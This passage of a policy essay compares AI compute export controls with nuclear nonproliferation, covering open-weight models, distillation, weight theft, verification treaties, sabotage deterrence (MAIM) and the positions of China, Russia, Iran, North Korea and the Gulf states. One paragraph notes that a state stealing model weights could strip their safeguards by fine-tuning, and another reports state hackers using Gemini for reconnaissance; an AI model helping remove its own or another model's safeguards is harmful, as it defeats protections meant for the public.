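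Developers also need compute for more than a single training run. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, this is because companies use huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks a company might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, but it would first have to find better methods, which takes many experiments.

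This helps to settle an argument between critics and supporters of chip controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI has outgrown controls centered on hardware, because developers such as DeepSeek can improve their models through efficiency instead. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that scale is increasingly an advantage in frontier AI, since more compute lets developers train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. The critics are right that a state can reach a known level of capability with less and less compute, but Feith's argument is stronger for a state that wants to lead, because it has to discover the methods that others later copy.

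### Getting a model without training it

A state can avoid the cost of training by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Scher and colleagues put the training compute for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. A single H100 would need about 400 years to train the model, but it can run the finished version. Export controls cannot recall a published model, and a user can run it on an isolated network without the developer's knowledge.

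Open weights matter most for states that could never train a leading model themselves. A country with a few hundred smuggled chips can run the same Chinese models as the PLA. But the country depends on companies continuing to publish their best work. If they stopped, its models would fall further behind every month, though for translation or document analysis that might not matter for years.

Distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers, also saves compute. At $10 per million tokens, a billion tokens of answers cost $10,000, and fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on them takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 18 hours on 16 H100s. The developer gets some of the benefit of the compute that went into the better model without paying for it. McFaul and Bresnick note that leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have reportedly distilled American models, so the PLA may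 already benefit indirectly from distillation.

Distillation has limits. The copy usually picks up the skills that the original model's answers demonstrate but remains weaker elsewhere. A developer that relies on distillation will also struggle to overtake the model it copies, and the company that runs that model can look for suspicious customers and block them. DeepSeek's researchers thought that losing distillation entirely would widen the Chinese lag to about nine months, which suggests that distillation shortens their lag by three to six months.

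Stealing the weights would give a state the better model. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The state would avoid the whole cost of training and of the experiments behind it, and could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Protection depends mainly on the companies' own security, because export controls do not stop spies. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into securing weights and into alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended.

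A stolen model goes out of date like any other, so a state that depends on theft has to keep stealing. It also needs chips to run the stolen model, as it would with an open-weight or distilled one. A few servers are enough for a small team of analysts, but running a million agents takes tens of thousands of chips.

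## Where the nuclear comparison fits compute and where it does not

AI chips and fissile material are both very hard to make, and a state that lacks them cannot make much progress by other means. This similarity is the main reason to apply the nuclear record to compute. How far it applies depends on whether compute meets the conditions under which denial and pressure affected nuclear programs.

### Fissile material and compute compared

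Compute has fewer suppliers than nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that each good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But a concentrated supply helps restrict access only if the suppliers cooperate. Washington and Moscow could jointly restrict nuclear exports because both already had the bomb and wanted to keep others from getting it. China has no such interest in chip controls because it is their main target, and it also makes its own chips.

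| | Fissile material | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Useful life | Thousands of years | A few years before newer chips outclass it |
| Reuse | Each bomb takes up several kilograms | One chip can train many models |
| Copying the finished product | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with a model's file can copy it |
| Signs of a program | Radiation and distinctive plants | Large data centers, which also serve civilians |
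| Enough for success | About 25 kg of highly enriched uranium | No agreed amount |

A country cannot copy an advanced chip from a diagram, just as Libya could not copy a centrifuge from one, but it can easily copy a trained model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites Girish Sastry and colleagues, who note that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

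Controls on chips can hinder a state for longer than controls on uranium, because chips have a short useful life. Once a state has enough uranium for its bombs, it can keep them for decades whatever suppliers do. A state that wants to stay near the frontier in AI has to keep buying or making new chips, even after its first success.

Outsiders can detect a large AI project about as easily as a reactor. The chips for a three-month training run of 10²⁶ operations draw some 40 megawatts, and satellites can find a data center of that size. But as Carl Robichaud points out in Asterisk, it is hard to distinguish harmful from harmless uses of the chips inside. Research is also much easier to hide than a large training run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods behind two leading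 models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Clusters that small use about 10 kilowatts each, and no known method could reliably find them all. However, many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

The most important difference may be that AI has no settled threshold like the amount of material needed for a bomb. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a first bomb, which gives inspectors an amount to look for and negotiators an amount to limit. For AI, Belfield describes 10²⁶ training operations as the usual line for extra scrutiny in 2024, while Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴. These thresholds differ by a factor of 100, and the capabilities achievable below either one would soon grow. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year,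 a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with 10²⁴ in about two and a half years.

### Commercial demand, partial success and racing suppliers

Only governments buy nuclear weapons, but companies build AI models to sell, so civilian buyers pay for most of what an army later uses. Suppose a model costs $10 billion and civilian buyers cover nine-tenths of that. The government then pays $1 billion instead of the $10 billion it would have spent on its own model. If a control triples the cost and customers still cover the same share, the government pays $3 billion, which is less than a third of what its own model would have cost without the control. The control is more effective if the higher price drives customers away, because the government must then make up the difference or accept a weaker model.

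A state may also have no separate military AI program to give up. South Korea could cancel its plutonium plant and keep its power reactors. Beijing could cancel a particular military system, but the Chinese armed forces mostly get their language models from civilian companies, and Beijing could not give up those models without giving up an industry. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a similar argument in a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so intertwined that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets.

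AI also pays off before it is finished. In the decision rule, a bomb is worth nothing until it works. Take one worth 5 a year, or 100 in all at a discount rate of 5 percent. Leaving aside the chance of failure, it is worth 70 today if it takes 7 years and 43 if it takes 17. Now suppose an AI capability will also be worth 5 a year when complete, but its yearly benefit grows evenly from zero until then. Its present value is

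(*v* / *T*) × (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*²,

where *v* is the final yearly benefit. This comes to 84 for 7 years and 67 for 17. Ten more years of waiting remove 39 percent of the bomb's value but only 20 percent of the AI's, so delay deters about half as well. A state that gives up on its most ambitious plans also keeps whatever it has built so far, whereas Libya had almost nothing to show after thirty years.

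This reasoning applies better to translation or target recognition than to a contest such as cyber warfare, where a half-finished capability may be of little use. It would fail altogether if some level of AI gave its first owner a decisive advantage. AI would then have a threshold, as nuclear weapons do, but nobody would know in advance where it was.

The United States leads the chip controls while racing to develop AI itself. It already had thousands of nuclear weapons when it organized the nuclear suppliers' cartel, so another state's restraint did not have to depend on American restraint. In AI, every advance by American companies gives China more to lose by standing still. Hatz describes a similar problem with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that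 the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

The AI race makes it cheaper for the United States to deny China chips. During the Cold War, Western companies lost sales when they could not supply the Soviet bloc. While AI chips are scarce, American data centers will buy many of the chips that Chinese companies cannot.

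### The case for the comparison and the treaties built on it

Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that governments do not agree on its dangers. Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, offers lessons from approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

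That is a good defense of the nuclear record as a source of ideas, but it gives much less support to a prediction that states will respond to more expensive chips as they did to more expensive centrifuges, because that prediction depends on the two cases being alike. Hatz's selection also somewhat favors the comparison. The review includes only works that use a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI, and a scholar who thought the comparison worthless would seldom write such a work.

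The comparison is strongest for hardware. Mauricio Baker, another of the researchers Hatz reviews, studied how inspectors verified nuclear arms control and concluded that verifying an AI treaty could be manageable if it focused on chips and if governments prepared the methods early.

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would apply the NPT's bargain to compute. A country could import the best chips only if an international agency certified its regulation of advanced AI. A government could therefore gain access by changing what it does, an inducement that current American controls on China lack. The plan assumes that progress will keep requiring more compute. Belfield acknowledges that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for it, and Scher and colleagues write that models trained with a given amount of compute are rapidly becoming more capable.

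Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and inspect any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster just under that limit would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and nearly five years to reach 10²⁴. The limits therefore work well together at first, but better methods would let small clusters do more each year, so the treaty would also restrict research. In a later paper, Scher lists 28 ways to enforce such restrictions, from rewards for whistleblowers to reviews of companies' code, and guesses that a legal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Scher calls that figure speculative.

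A treaty like this depends on the two leading AI powers agreeing to it, so it could not deter either one if that power was determined to continue. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. The treaty might work well against other countries, where the NPT also did best. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a more modest arrangement, a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones. Governments would then at least have something to give up.

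### Sabotage as an added penalty

Chip controls mostly raise the cost and length of a program, *C* and *T*. A threat to attack AI projects would raise the penalties, *S*. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and model tampering to destroying data centers or chip supply chains. It also says such a standoff may be the default.

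A state can avoid an attack by holding back, but it can't avoid most chip controls that way. The direct loss from an attack could be fairly small, though. Huawei's Horinger campus cost about $6.4 billion, so a 3 percent risk each year of losing it is an expected loss of about $190 million a year. Alibaba invests that much in less than three days. So the threat would have to deter mainly through lost time or the fear of a wider war.

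It also requires rivals to see how far a project has progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often could not. A government might mistake chips bought for a national cloud service for a bid for superintelligence, and start a conflict over nothing. It might also miss a breakthrough in algorithms, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programs has the same problem, but there the rival at least knows what a finished weapon is. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, proposals of this kind assume that there is a level of progress that rivals can monitor and interrupt in time. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also employs Scher.)

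Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that a state that can hide its role in an attack has little reason to fear retaliation. A state that is losing the race might even welcome an exchange in which both sides lose data centers, since the leader would lose more. Mutual sabotage may therefore deter the leader much more than the state that is behind.

Defenders of the idea can reply that the threat will exist whether or not anyone recommends it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that states have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage because a rival with superintelligence might quickly develop new weapons and overcome nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, also in the collection, doubts that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power could respond with decoys, systems cut off from networks and other ways of delivering its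 weapons, and no attacker could test a disarming strike in advance. If Fearon is right, states have less reason to risk a war over AI, although leaders might still act on an exaggerated fear.

Other RAND researchers want to make sabotage less tempting. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favors mutual restraint over threats of preventive war. Resilience weakens MAIM, because the threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent when the industry can withstand it. The nuclear record also gives some reason to be cautious about sabotage. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq built a larger program in secret, and small research clusters are easier to hide than the calutrons Iraq used to enrich uranium.

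### China

Dependence on the United States and the terms it offers vary greatly from one state to another.

| | China | Russia, Iran and North Korea | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of chips | Its own makers, rented and smuggled chips | Smuggling, with China as a possible supplier | Licensed American chips |
| Dependence on the United States | Moderate for chips, low for security | Very low | Very high |
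| Offered in return for restraint | Little that depends on military AI | Almost nothing | Chips and closer defense ties |

China meets few of the conditions under which pressure ended nuclear programs. It does not rely on American protection, it has a large market to pay for domestic chips, and it is pursuing a huge expansion of computing capacity. Restraint would not free its companies from the controls either. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the rules still depend on where a company or its parent is headquartered, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

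The controls can still hurt China by limiting how many chips it gets, because no supplier can secretly replace millions of them. How much this matters depends on China's strategy. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first, learn from them through espionage, and then put the technology to better use. A follower needs much less compute for research than a leader does, but it would still need many chips to run what it had copied.

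### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia, Iran and North Korea are the closest AI counterparts to the states that persisted with nuclear programs. They have dangerous enemies, they already bear heavy sanctions, and Washington has little left to threaten them with. None has a chip industry close to China's, so they cannot compete with the leading AI companies. The evidence suggests they are trying to use AI rather than lead in it.

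Russia lost legal access to advanced chips after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped Russia 1,111 Dell servers of a type used for AI, worth $300 million, between April and August. If each held eight chips, Russia got nearly 9,000, or about half a percent of the compute China had at the end of 2025. The declared value was about $270,000 a server, close to the ordinary price, so Russia may have paid little extra. A developer with all these chips in one cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 11 months, but the chips probably went to several buyers.

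Russian companies also save compute by building on foreign models. Yandex and T-Bank have developed Russian-language models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used a small Nvidia computer to find targets. Nvidia sells such computers in large numbers for robots and other machines, so they are much harder to keep from Russia than data-center chips.

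Iran unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025. Its hackers have also used American AI without importing any chips. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed hackers it tracked, and that their tasks included researching defense organizations and software flaws.

Little is known about North Korea's chips, but some of its aims are public. A 2024 study by Hyuk Kim for 38 North, a website that covers the country, found that North Korean scientists had used reinforcement learning in a war-game simulation. State media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. Neither project necessarily needs many chips. The government stole $1.5 billion of cryptocurrency in one theft, so it can afford a few hundred chips at almost any price.

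For Russia, Iran and North Korea, compute controls put leading models out of reach but do little to stop modest military uses. China may have more leverage over these states than the United States does. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could restrict future Chinese models, for instance after someone used one to attack Chinese interests. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models' weights, the three states would lose their easiest source of good models. The Soviet Union once restrained its allies' nuclear ambitions, but China has shown less interest in doing the same for AI.

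### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia depend on American protection, as South Korea and Taiwan did in the 1970s, and also on American chips. Both have very large AI plans. The UAE is developing a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). One part of it, Stargate UAE, will use 1 gigawatt. At 2 kilowatts for each of Nvidia's newest chips, that could support about 1.25 million H100 equivalents, two-thirds of what China had at the end of 2025.

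Washington can slow these plans. In November 2025 Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The same day, the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 GB300 chips for Humain and for G42, the Abu Dhabi company developing Stargate UAE. That is less than 6 percent of what Humain wanted, but roughly as much compute as the whole Horinger campus. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced another 27,000 chips, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. Nvidia remained committed to the region that month, according to *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026).

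The UAE has since earned easier access to AI chips. In July 2026 the United States exempted the UAE government and approved companies from licenses for them. The companies include G42 and American firms such as Amazon and xAI, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). The official reasons show what Washington wanted in return. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support for American security interests, including the military operation against Iran, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) adds its commitments to protect sensitive American technology. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) also links the chips to the two countries' May 2025 agreement on AI.

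This kind of conditional bargain worked when the United States asked South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it, not to build a bomb. It is asking the Gulf states, however, to keep chips away from its rivals, and it rewards them with more AI. The bargain may deter chip diversion while increasing the Gulf states' own AI capabilities.

American leverage also depends on partners believing that good behavior will secure their access. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the Commerce Department damaged that belief in June 2026, when it began requiring a license for any foreign person to use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Access to the more widely used model returned on July 1, but the French president had already warned that European governments could not build on models that someone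 might switch off overnight.

A Gulf government might draw the same conclusion about chips. For now it has few alternatives, since Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. Washington's leverage over the Gulf will weaken if Huawei starts exporting them. Every sudden cutoff also gives partners another reason to help pay for a Chinese alternative.
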